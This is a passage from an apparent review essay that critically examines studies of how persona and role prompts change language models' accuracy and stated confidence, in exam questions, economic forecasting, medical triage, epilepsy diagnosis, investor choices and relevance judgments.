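Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this directly, and there are reasons to doubt that the models lost access to the facts.

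The experimenters showed each model five solved examples and a question, then counted the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, without having it write one. A persona that disturbs those letter probabilities will lower the score even if the model could still have written the right answer. Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which looks more like a fixed preference for certain letters than like forgetting.

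For social science and for MMLU's "other" category, Hu and colleagues' matched persona was a description of a helpful assistant, not an expert. Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy only in those two categories. It scored the same with the STEM expert and humanities scholar personas as with no persona. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four categories, which is inconsistent with these results. For R1-Llama-8B, replacing the default system message with an empty one was alone enough to cause most of the 2.6-point loss.

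Most of these models scored similarly with the matched persona and the average persona, so much of the loss may come from having any persona at all. In that case, an expert and a novice could be about equally accurate, but neither would be comparable with the model without a role.

Changing a model's personality by adjusting its neurons can reduce accuracy even more than role prompts do. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found neurons that were more active in text showing a trait such as extraversion, then amplified or suppressed them while the model answered, without role prompts. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings reduced accuracy on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Low extraversion reduced it the most, by an average of 39.5 points. All ten settings raised scores on a test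 of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

High and low settings of the same trait both hurt reasoning, so the cause may be interference with the neurons rather than the personality. In the Qwen family, the effect on reasoning was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues' results on GPQA are less informative because the four models scored only 28% to 30% before any steering, which left little room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing.

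### Students and economists

A test can also be too easy to show a difference. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. The models answered as 15 students from different social backgrounds, ranging from a low-income rural student who "struggles with basic algebra" to a prodigy taking university courses. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly in every role, but harder questions might still have shown a difference.

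Claude scored 95.0% as the poorer students and 91.1% as the richer ones. Suresh estimates that richer students lead by 15.5 points among real test-takers. Claude's gap of 3.9 points is about one question out of 28 and was not significant (p = 0.15). It became significant when Suresh used 45 personas and 54 questions, but that analysis treated the personas as the sample, so it doesn't show whether the gap would appear on other questions. The gap vanished when Suresh repeated the smaller experiment with some randomness in Claude's answers. Claude still got about 95% right when given a persona described as weak at algebra, so a low-knowledge role doesn't always lower accuracy.

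The accuracy of economic forecasts is measured by the size of their errors. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area for 50 rounds of a European Central Bank survey. They compared forecasts made using 2,368 personas with expertise in economics to forecasts from 100 runs per round without a persona. The typical error with personas differed from the typical error without them by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

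A rough equivalence test is possible from Iadisernia and Camassa's figures, although they didn't run one. The implied standard error is about 0.01 points, which puts the 90% confidence interval well within 0.05 points of zero, while the forecast errors mostly ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because forecasts made in the same round are not independent, but the interval is still much better evidence of equal accuracy than the p-value alone.

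The result may depend on the prompt, which also included the bank's latest press release and current economic data. Given this information, the forecasts varied little across personas, with a standard deviation typically below 0.05 points, compared with at least 0.16 among human forecasters. Iadisernia and Camassa note that in an earlier study of a similar US survey, replacing detailed personas with a generic forecaster did make the forecasts less accurate.

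Expert roles also made little difference to the accuracy of longer written answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on a five-point scale. Accuracy averaged 4.05 both without a role and with a simple expert role, and 3.99 to 4.01 with more detailed roles chosen to fit the question. The detailed roles made answers deeper but less clear. Because another model rated the answers, these results are weaker evidence than scores based on an answer key.

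### When accuracy is constant enough

A change in accuracy matters more when the change in confidence is small. If an expert role raises stated confidence by 30 points and accuracy moves by up to 5 points up or down, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 25 to 35 points. If the role raises confidence by only 5 points, the same range of accuracy changes means the gap could grow by 0 to 10 points.

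When confidence shifts a lot between two expert roles, or between an expert role and no role, it is reasonable to treat accuracy as constant, provided that the model writes out its answers and doesn't refuse. The evidence is strongest for economic forecasts where the model is given the data. On hard science questions, accuracy could still differ by several points.

It is unsafe to assume that accuracy stays the same when a model is assigned the role of a toddler or child. For layperson roles, whether the assumption is safe depends on the model. It is also unsafe for small open models scored by letter probabilities. Role prompts changed accuracy in some clinical tasks, and so did some personality prompts. None of these studies covers the newest models, so anyone using those would have to measure accuracy again in each role.

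A researcher can hold accuracy constant by collecting one set of answers and asking the model to rate its confidence in them under different roles. Meyer and colleagues did this when they tested differently worded requests for confidence. The drawback is that the model may rate these answers differently from ones it gave in the assigned role.

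## Medical roles in triage and epilepsy diagnosis

Role prompts had no consistent effect on accuracy in general exam questions, but they had large effects in two clinical studies, one where language models decided how urgently patients needed care and another where they located the source of epileptic seizures. Some medical roles improved the models' scores, and measured calibration or confidence also changed. Much of this could come from a change in which answer a model tends to give, without any improvement in its medical judgment.

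### Emergency roles in triage

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical language models on triage. The models read a description of a patient and replied with one letter: A for staying home, B for routine care or C for emergency care. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 (7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters), which reason at length before answering. The fifth was MedGemma-27B, which answers without lengthy reasoning.

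The role was one sentence in the system message, "You are a" followed by the persona, and everything else stayed the same. The personas were an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse and a helpful assistant, and one condition had no persona. Two more versions described the physician as "bold" or "cautious".

One set of cases came from a hospital's records of 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain). The other set contained 201 routine-care cases described by their symptoms. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, that Abdullahi and colleagues report for the medical roles.

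| | Emergency cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | up to about +20 | about −10 |
| ECE (lower is better) | up to about −20 | higher |
| Consistency rate | about +4 for the 72B model, mixed for others | about −20 for some smaller models |

A 10-point drop on the routine cases is about 20 patients. The paper's abstract describes the losses on these cases as comparable to the gains on emergencies, so some losses may have been larger.

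Across all cases, Abdullahi and colleagues found only a modest improvement. Emergencies make up 88% of the cases, so a model that gained 20 points on them and lost 10 on the rest would gain about 16 overall. Either the typical gain was well below 20 points or the researchers weighted the two sets equally.

### Calibration from the probabilities of the labels

Abdullahi and colleagues calculated ECE from the token probabilities of the three letters and did not ask the models to state their confidence. The results therefore don't show whether a model would state higher confidence as a physician than as an assistant.

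The letter with the highest probability can also differ from the letter the model writes. The consistency rate measures how often the two agree:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(y_{\text{gen},i} = y_{\text{logit},i})$$

Here $y_{\text{gen},i}$ is the letter in the model's reply to case $i$, $y_{\text{logit},i}$ is the most probable letter, and the term in the sum is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. Replies without a readable letter don't count. Abdullahi and colleagues use the rate to judge whether a role changes the model's underlying preference between the labels or only what it writes. The rate also matters for calibration because, when it is low, the label probabilities are a poor guide to confidence in the advice the model gives. For some smaller models, the rate fell by about 20 points on routine cases.

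ECE can improve without any change in confidence. If a model has 90% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 30 points to 10. Abdullahi and colleagues report ECE but not average confidence, so they show that calibration changed along with accuracy, but not whether the roles affected confidence.

### Better judgment or more "emergency" answers?

Almost all of the hospital patients presumably have the same right answer, because a suspected stroke calls for emergency care. Abdullahi and colleagues don't give the number of cases with each label. If C (emergency) is the right answer for every hospital case and no routine case, a model that always answered C would score 100% on the hospital cases, 0% on the routine cases and 88% overall. An emergency role could therefore raise accuracy just by making a model more likely to answer "emergency".

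Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from response tendency, compares two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of emergencies that the model calls emergencies, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of routine cases that it calls emergencies. The ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A model that becomes readier to answer "emergency" raises both rates and can leave $d'$ unchanged.

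In the hypothetical example below, the model has 90% confidence throughout, and every routine case that it doesn't call an emergency counts as right.

| | No persona | Emergency physician |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (accuracy on emergencies) | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy on routine cases | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence gap on emergencies, in points | +30 | +10 |
| Confidence gap on routine cases, in points | +10 | +30 |
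| $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Accuracy on all 1,667 cases | 62% | 78% |

The role improves accuracy and calibration on emergencies and worsens both on routine cases, much like the published pattern, although neither ability nor confidence has changed. The overall gain comes entirely from the mix of cases. With equal numbers of emergencies and routine cases, accuracy would be 70% in both columns.

One of the study's measures is "risk propensity", the share of all cases that a model labels as emergencies. Medical roles raised it by up to 21 points, with the largest increase in the 7B model. A general tendency to answer "emergency" would produce this increase, but because 88% of the cases are emergencies, a model that got better at recognizing them would also give that answer more often.

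"Risk sensitivity" is the ratio of over-triage errors (too urgent) to under-triage errors (not urgent enough). Medical roles raised this ratio too, by up to 0.76 in the 70B model. The increase also fits a response tendency, but the ratio can rise simply because a model misses fewer emergencies.

The routine cases are better evidence. Accuracy on them fell, as it would if the role made the model more inclined to answer "emergency". Better medical judgment should have raised accuracy or at least left it unchanged. This inclination is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the effect. It isn't certain, because Abdullahi and colleagues don't break down the errors on routine cases, and some could be confusions between staying home and routine care. The two sets also differ in format, since the hospital cases include vital signs and medical history.

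The models were not simply answering "emergency" to everything. As a cautious physician, the 72B model gave that answer in 72% of cases and had a risk sensitivity of 0.14. If $u$ is the number of emergencies it missed, and the labels follow the split between the two sets, then

$$1{,}466 - u + 0.14u = 0.72 \times 1{,}667$$

which gives about 310 missed emergencies and 43 routine patients sent to the emergency department, or roughly a fifth of each group. A model that misses this many emergencies gains a lot from any push toward C.

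The adjectives had much less effect than the medical role. In the 72B model, the cautious physician chose emergency care more often than the bold one (72% to 69%), as might be expected, but in MedGemma the bold physician chose it more often (87% to 85%). Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that such wording is not a reliable way to control how much risk a model takes.

The emergency department may be the important part of the role. An emergency physician's patients are more likely to have an emergency than a family doctor's, and a model that takes this into account will raise its probability of C for every patient. That assumption is right for the hospital patients but wrong for the routine ones. Abdullahi and colleagues call personas "behavioral priors", a term that is almost literal here.

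A primary-care physician role would test this explanation, but Abdullahi and colleagues didn't include one. If roles mainly change the expected mix of patients, that role should help on routine cases and hurt on emergencies. Another test would be to measure how well the probability of label C separates emergencies from routine cases under each role, using AUROC. If the AUROC stays the same while the average probability of C rises, the model has not become better at telling the two apart, and a developer could get the same gain without a role by accepting C at a lower probability.

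Medical roles can also make advice look safer. Abdullahi and colleagues had three clinician co-authors compare answers to 50 patient-safety questions without knowing which role had produced each answer. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident in their choice, they preferred the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time. The questions had been chosen so that a panel of three language models preferred the medical role's answer on half of them, so the clinicians seem to have favored it more than the models did. When the clinicians judged the reasoning behind triage decisions, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments.

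### Specialist roles in epilepsy diagnosis

The epilepsy study, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), measured confidence more directly. Models read 1,269 short descriptions of seizure symptoms and estimated how likely it was that the seizure began in each of seven brain regions. The region rated most likely counted as the model's answer. The right answer was the region whose surgical removal had stopped the patient's seizures.

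GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, both from 2023, were tested with prompts that contained no solved examples. Each model was told that it was an AI assistant, a medical assistant, a neurologist or an expert epileptologist. Compared with the AI assistant role, the expert epileptologist role raised GPT-4's score by 13.68% and its confidence by 9%. It raised Mixtral's score by 4.47% and its confidence by 8%.

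GPT-4's 13.68% gain is in percentage points. In *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, GPT-4 scored 38.42% as an AI assistant and 52.27% with the standard prompt, which already used the epileptologist role. The difference is 13.85 points, close to the reported gain, while a relative increase of 13.68% would have raised the score to only 43.7%. Mixtral's gain is presumably in points too.

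The score is an F1 score, not accuracy. For each region, it combines the share of the model's answers naming that region that are right with the share of that region's cases that the model finds. Dani and colleagues average the seven scores, giving more weight to common regions. A program that always names the most common region scores 38.21%. GPT-4 scored almost exactly that in the AI assistant role, and its score in the medical assistant role, 38.25%, was slightly lower than in the AI assistant role. So its score did not rise steadily with the medical expertise of its role, although the published article says it did.

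Always naming the most common region is right more often than its F1 score suggests. If a share $p$ of the cases belong to that region and every case has one right answer, accuracy is $p$ and the weighted F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

An F1 score of 38.21% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%, which GPT-4 may have reached as an AI assistant by naming the same region nearly every time. As an epileptologist, it must have varied its answers more to reach an F1 score of 52%, but its accuracy could have risen by much less than 14 points, or not at all.

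Scoring rules could also have contributed. Dani and colleagues count a missing likelihood as 0% and, according to the preprint, break ties by picking the first of the tied regions. The temporal lobe comes first in their list and is probably the most common region. A reply with no usable numbers would then count as "temporal lobe", so a generic assistant that often declined to give likelihoods would score about the same as the program that always names one region.

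GPT-4's answers in the epileptologist role still contained information about where seizures begin. It scored 52.27%, compared with an average of about 41.5% when Dani and colleagues shuffled the right answers among the descriptions. Two clinicians scored 48.77% and 46.75% on a sample of the descriptions. These results are better evidence than the triage study offers that a specialist role can produce more informative answers. They don't show that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge in the AI assistant role, since the likelihoods it assigns can vary sensibly from case to case even if it always ranks the same region most likely.

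Mixtral's result is harder to trust. An early version of the preprint gave the model's score with the standard prompt as 23.07%, and a later version gives 51.66%. This change is more than six times as large as the role effect.

### Why the confidence gap can't be calculated

Confidence and F1 rose together in both models. The two measures are on different scales, so the changes in the gap between them (a 4.7-point decrease for GPT-4 and a 3.5-point increase for Mixtral) are not meaningful.

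The models wrote out their likelihoods, so these are a form of stated confidence. But Dani and colleagues summarized them by how concentrated they were, using entropy:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 7}, \qquad H = -\sum_{r=1}^{7} p_r \log_2 p_r$$

Here $p_r$ is the likelihood for region $r$. The score $C$ is 1 when a model puts everything on one region and 0 when it spreads the likelihood evenly over all seven. It depends on all seven numbers, not just the one for the chosen region:

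| Likelihood of the chosen region | Remaining 40% | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | all on one other region | 0.65 |
| 60% | evenly over the other six | 0.29 |

In both cases the model assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right. A role that made a model rule out a few unlikely regions would raise the score without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

Calculating the confidence gap for each role requires the average likelihood of the chosen region and the share of right answers. Dani and colleagues report only F1 and the entropy score for the roles, although they measured calibration with Brier scores when comparing prompting methods, such as adding solved examples. It is also unclear whether the 9% and 8% are percentage-point or relative changes, and the discussion section gives the increase in confidence as 10%.

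### Doctor roles on medical exams

Roles made little difference in a test of models newer than GPT-4 and Mixtral. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with seven doctor roles on three sets of medical exam questions. Accuracy with a role was generally within 2 points of accuracy without one, and most differences were not statistically significant. The table shows results for three of the roles on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

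| Model | Medical student | Emergency doctor | Expert doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 89.8% |

The medical student role did slightly better than the emergency doctor role in all three models. If emergency roles improved medical knowledge in general, they should have helped somewhat here. If they mainly make a model more likely to answer "emergency", there is no reason to expect a benefit, because the options change from question to question and no single answer is right most of the time. The triage and epilepsy tasks both used a fixed set of answers, one of which was right in more than half of the cases.

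The difference in results is unlikely to come only from the choice of models. Two of the HuatuoGPT models in the triage study are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, and Liang and colleagues tested both base families on the exams. They didn't measure confidence, so a model's confidence could have been much higher in the expert doctor role than in the medical student role while its accuracy stayed about the same.

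## Investor, manager and personality prompts

Roles such as physicist, layman and neurologist mainly indicate how much a person knows, while investor, manager and personality roles indicate more about how someone makes decisions. Xu and colleagues found high confidence when models played experts and low confidence when they played laymen, but the models may have been predicting how well those people would score. That explanation is weaker for roles that imply no particular knowledge of the questions. Investor and personality prompts also changed stated confidence, though often by only a few percentage points. The effect of a manager role is still unknown.

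### Rational and retail investors

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve language models 16 questions that psychologists have used to reveal biases in people. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and smaller and older versions of each. Each model answered every question 100 times. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

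One preference question starts by giving the model $1,000. The model can then take another $500, or a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second version it starts with $2,000, and must either give up $500 or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues call that pattern "human-like" and count taking the sure amount both times as rational. (They class gambling both times as "other", although expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, allows it for someone who likes risk.)

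The baseline prompt had no role. To assign one, the researchers added a sentence at the top that told the model to think of itself as one of the following:

- **Rational investor:** "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework"
- **Retail investor:** "a real-world retail investor who makes economic and financial decisions"

The model gave, in order, its choice, its confidence from 0 to 1, a brief explanation and a letter indicating whether it described its reasoning as mainly intuitive or mainly analytical.

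The table gives the effect of each role on the six preference questions, in percentage points compared with the baseline.

| | Rational investor | Retail investor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.9 | +6.6 | −6.0 |
| Reasoning labeled analytical | +11.4 | −8.0 |
| Rational choices | +4.3 | −3.9 |
| Rational choices, controlling for confidence and reasoning type | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The roles moved confidence in opposite directions, but the changes may be tiny. Bini and colleagues reported how often confidence exceeded 0.9, the median in their data, but not the average. If 6.6% of replies went from 0.90 to 0.95 and the rest stayed the same, average confidence would rise by a third of a percentage point.

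The confidence regressions also use about 2,400 fewer replies than the choice regressions, and two models produced that many replies. Probit regressions with a separate term for each model have to drop any model whose confidence is always or never above 0.9. If two models were dropped for this reason, the effect averaged over all twelve models is about 5.5 points, not 6.6.

The result for the retail investor is less certain than the one for the rational investor. Bini and colleagues treated replies to the same question as related, which leaves six independent groups. With so few groups, an effect needs to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 2. The rise for the rational investor is 3.3 standard errors from zero, and the drop for the retail investor is 1.9.

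Comparing a role prompt with a prompt that has no extra sentence can also mislead. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding approval, criticism or even an irrelevant remark to a prompt raised stated confidence. The rational investor's extra confidence could therefore come partly from the added sentence itself, whatever it said. This can't explain the retail investor's drop in confidence. The difference of about 13 points between the two roles is better evidence that the role has an effect, because both prompts had an added sentence of similar length. But the rational investor's sentence also names a method for making decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of identity.

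These results don't show whether the models became better or worse calibrated, because preference questions have no right answers and the prompt didn't specify what the "confidence level" should refer to. The belief questions would have been better for detecting a change in calibration, since they have right answers and two of them test overconfidence directly. One of those two follows the 2008 study by Moore and Healy that Xu and colleagues also used. Bini and colleagues left the belief questions out of their confidence analysis because the roles had little effect on the answers.

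### Did confidence change the choices?

Bini and colleagues conclude that the roles affect choices through confidence and reasoning type. They base this on a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another by way of a third. In simplified form, with $R$ equal to 1 when the prompt has a role and 0 when it doesn't, the regressions are

$$M_k = a_k R, \qquad Y = cR, \qquad Y = c'R + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2$$

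Here $Y$ is whether the choice is rational, $M_1$ is whether confidence exceeds 0.9, and $M_2$ is whether the model labels its reasoning analytical. If the role affects $Y$ through $M_1$ and $M_2$, its remaining effect $c'$ should be smaller than its total effect $c$. For the rational investor, $c$ was 4.3 points and $c'$ was 0.1.

The calculation shows that the role, confidence, reasoning type and choices are related, but not that confidence changed the choices. The researchers assigned the role, but the model produced the confidence itself. In this experiment, it also wrote the confidence number after the choice. A language model writes its reply in order, so the number can't have influenced the choice. At best, the number reflects something inside the model that came before both the choice and the number.

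The model's choices could also influence its confidence. In the invented example below, the role directly changes only the choices, and the model is more confident after a rational choice than after any other.

| | No role | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choices | 40% | 50% |
| Confidence above 0.9 after a rational choice | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence above 0.9 after another choice | 30% | 30% |
| All replies with confidence above 0.9 | 50% | 55% |
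| Rational share of replies above 0.9 | 64% | 73% |
| Rational share of the other replies | 16% | 22% |

The role raises rational choices by 10 points, but by only 9 or 6 points among replies with similar confidence. A mediation analysis would therefore attribute part of the effect to confidence, even though confidence did not influence any choice.

This probably doesn't fully explain the real results. The share of replies labeled analytical rose by 11.4 points, more than twice the rise in rational choices, so many of the new labels probably came with unchanged choices. The simplest explanation is that a model playing a rational investor describes itself the way a rational investor would. It may report higher confidence for the same reason.

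Differences between questions may also explain some of the correlation between confidence and rational choices. Without a role, the four largest models gave either 100 rational replies out of 100 or none in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and preference question. Choices varied so little within each combination that most of the correlation must come from comparing different questions and models. The regressions adjust for the model but not for the question, so if one question tends to draw both rational choices and high confidence, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

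Even if the causal assumptions were right, confidence would account for only a small part of the rational investor's effect. Multiplying the role's effect on each mediator by that mediator's link to rational choices gives a rough split:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{confidence:}\quad & 0.066 \times 0.143 \approx 0.9 \text{ points} \\ \text{reasoning type:}\quad & 0.114 \times 0.400 \approx 4.6 \text{ points}\end{aligned}$$

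The two don't add up to 4.3 because the actual regressions are not linear. The 0.143 is about as large as its standard error, so confidence may contribute nothing. For the retail investor, confidence accounts for a larger share in the same calculation, 1.9 of the 4.9 points.

To test whether writing down a confidence level contributes to the effect, the researchers could ask for the choice alone, without a confidence level or reasoning type. If the role still raised rational choices by about four points, writing down a confidence level would play no part in the effect. They could also insert a randomly chosen confidence level into the reply before the model makes its choice and check whether the choice changes with it.

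### Managers and executives

Real finance chiefs tend to be too sure of their forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reported that stock-market returns fell within executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time. A language model could have learned from its training text that managers sound certain, and so could state higher confidence when it plays one. But a limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that tested this by comparing stated confidence under manager, executive and junior roles.

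Comparing a model's confidence as a manager and as a junior employee would be useful because rank is weak evidence of how much someone knows about, for example, chemistry. If the model stated 90% confidence on chemistry questions as a manager and 75% as a junior employee, the difference would more likely reflect a learned association between rank and certainty than a prediction of how each would score.

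The available studies measure managers' decisions instead. *The Role of Roles* (Guler, Cahalane and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of ChatGPT on judging possible phishing emails, deciding whether to launch software that might be flawed, and making decisions about a troubled IT project. In each task, the model played either a human, such as a student, shareholder or product manager, or an AI that gives recommendations. It often showed the same biases as people when playing a human, but was more consistent and less affected by factors such as emotion and framing when playing an AI. Because the study compares human roles with AI roles, it can't show whether a manager role has effects that other human roles don't.

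*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced CEO-Bench, in which a model plays the chief executive of a company. The prompt includes conflicting advice from the executives in charge of finance, technology, operations and marketing. The model decides which divisions to take money from, which to give it to and how much to move. The paper tested five models, including Gemma-4-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, once on each of 13 scenarios.

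Dai and colleagues scored each plan on four components. One of them, "conditional boldness", measures how well the amount moved suits the company's situation, so a cautious plan can score well when the company is short of cash. Every model scored lowest on this component, from 58 to 70, while scores for following the rules of the scenario ranged from 79 to 93. One common failure was to fall back on a conservative plan when the situation was ambiguous, contrary to the stereotype of the overconfident executive.

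A bold decision is in any case different from a high stated probability. Suppose that a project gains $G$ if it succeeds and loses $L$ if it fails. Someone who wants the highest average return should go ahead if the probability of success is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{G + L}$$

With a gain of $60 million and a loss of $40 million, the threshold is 40% for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. For someone who counts every dollar lost as two, it is 80/140, or 57%. If both think the project has a 50% chance of success, the first will approve it and the second will reject it. A role could likewise change a model's decisions by moving its threshold, even if its probability estimate stays the same. If a role changed the estimate but the new figure stayed on the same side of the threshold, the decisions would not change.

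CEO-Bench can't separate a model's confidence in a plan from its willingness to take risks, because the plans contain no probability of success. Each model labels its plan "conservative", "moderate" or "bold", but the label describes the size of the change, not its chance of working. Every model also plays the chief executive, so there is no junior role or role-free prompt for comparison. A direct test would use projects with known outcomes, give every role the same facts, and ask for the probability of success separately from the decision.

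### Personality and relevance judgments

The evidence on personality is more direct, because it comes from a task with an answer key and includes confidence in individual answers. Search engine developers can use language models instead of people to judge which passages answer a query. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the relevance of passages from 0 to 3, and counted a rating as right if it matched a human's. Their three test sets contained about 15,500 passages.

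The personalities came from the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write a prompt for a high and a low level of each trait, and compared these ten personalities with a prompt that had none. After each rating, they used a separate prompt to repeat the personality, show the rating and ask the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the rating was correct. That prompt also began by calling the model an expert in evaluating relevance, whichever personality it had been assigned.

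Two scores summarize the confidence levels:

$$R_O = 1 - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad R_U = \bar{c}_{\text{right}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average confidence in wrong ratings and $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ is the average confidence in right ones. A high $R_O$ means the model avoids overconfidence when it is wrong, and a high $R_U$ means it avoids underconfidence when it is right. A third score, HMR, is the harmonic mean of $R_O$ and $R_U$.

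Low conscientiousness was better than no personality on both $R_O$ and HMR in all 24 combinations of model, test set and prompt format. The table shows the scores converted back into average confidence for the prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell shows the result without a personality, then with low conscientiousness, averaged over the three test sets. Agreement with the human ratings is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

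| Model | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% → 82.0% | 95.5% → 94.3% | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% → 69.7% | 91.2% → 84.6% | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 86.0% → 84.3% | 94.1% → 93.3% | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.5% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 89.9% | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% → 44.1% | 39.1% → 45.1% | 0.08 → 0.03 |

Confidence in wrong ratings fell in every model. In the first four, it fell slightly more than confidence in right ratings, so the drop was not uniform. Llama-3-8B was unusual because, without a personality, it was more confident when wrong than when right. It may have confused low relevance with low confidence, since most passages were irrelevant.

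HMR is a poor guide to calibration. A model that gives the same confidence $c$ to every rating has $R_O = 1 - c$ and $R_U = c$, so its HMR is $2c(1-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $c = 0.5$. GPT-4o's best HMR under any personality was 0.36, so a model that always says 50% would score higher, even though its confidence would carry no information. HMR also does not depend on how often the model is right. If a model's confidence is high, lowering every confidence value will usually raise its HMR.

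The wording of the prompts explains some of the other results. The high-neuroticism prompt, which instructed models to be self-critical and to "voice insecurity", also reduced overconfidence in most models. With that prompt, GPT-4o's confidence in wrong ratings fell to 79.2%, while its agreement with humans rose slightly, so worse ratings can't explain the drop. The low-neuroticism prompt included an instruction to "convey confidence", and GPT-4o's confidence in wrong ratings rose to 91.5%. But models don't always follow such cues. The high-extraversion prompt also instructed GPT-4o to be confident, yet its confidence in wrong ratings stayed about the same, at 86.4%.

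The low-conscientiousness prompt describes someone who dislikes schedules, leaves tasks until the last minute and has a relaxed tone. It doesn't mention confidence, so the model itself must have connected this personality with lower confidence.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the personalities' confidence levels helped predict human ratings. They trained a classifier on all eleven ratings and confidence levels, using 10% of a fourth test set for training. With GPT-4o-mini and no step-by-step reasoning, agreement was 0.364, compared with 0.321 when the classifier used only the ratings and 0.311 for the best single personality. The confidence levels clearly helped, but it's less clear that the personalities did, because the researchers didn't train a classifier on the rating and confidence from the prompt without a personality, or on eleven repeated runs of that prompt.

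### When lower confidence is justified

Lower confidence improves calibration only if accuracy doesn't fall as much. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 agreed with humans about as often when they were prompted to be low in conscientiousness, so their overconfidence probably decreased a little. Llama-3-70B is different because its agreement fell by more than a quarter.

Chen and colleagues don't report plain accuracy, so the confidence gap has to be estimated. If a share $A$ of the ratings are right,

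$$\text{gap} = A\,\bar{c}_{\text{right}} + (1 - A)\,\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} - A$$

If Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%, its average confidence would drop from 85% to 79% and its confidence gap from 35 points to 34. It would be almost exactly as overconfident as before, even though $R_O$ improved from 0.22 to 0.30. High conscientiousness instead raised the model's confidence in wrong ratings to 83.1%, but its accuracy also fell slightly, with agreement dropping to 0.18.

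Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) reported that low conscientiousness also substantially reduced accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, they tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models on general knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. The size of the reduction is uncertain because their figures conflict. In one place they give average scores of 0.846 for high conscientiousness and 0.700 for low, apparently on MMLU, but their results table gives 0.862 and 0.822. Both pairs compare high with low conscientiousness, so neither shows how far a model falls from its normal score.

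Their prompt was also much stronger than the one in the relevance study. Among other traits, it described the model as "extremely" messy, irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless, and the model may give worse answers to fit that description. It also included "extremely unsure", which would be a problem in any study of confidence. When Fitz and colleagues combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B lost less than three points on MMLU. Low conscientiousness therefore doesn't reduce knowledge scores by a fixed amount, and researchers need to measure accuracy with the exact prompt they use.

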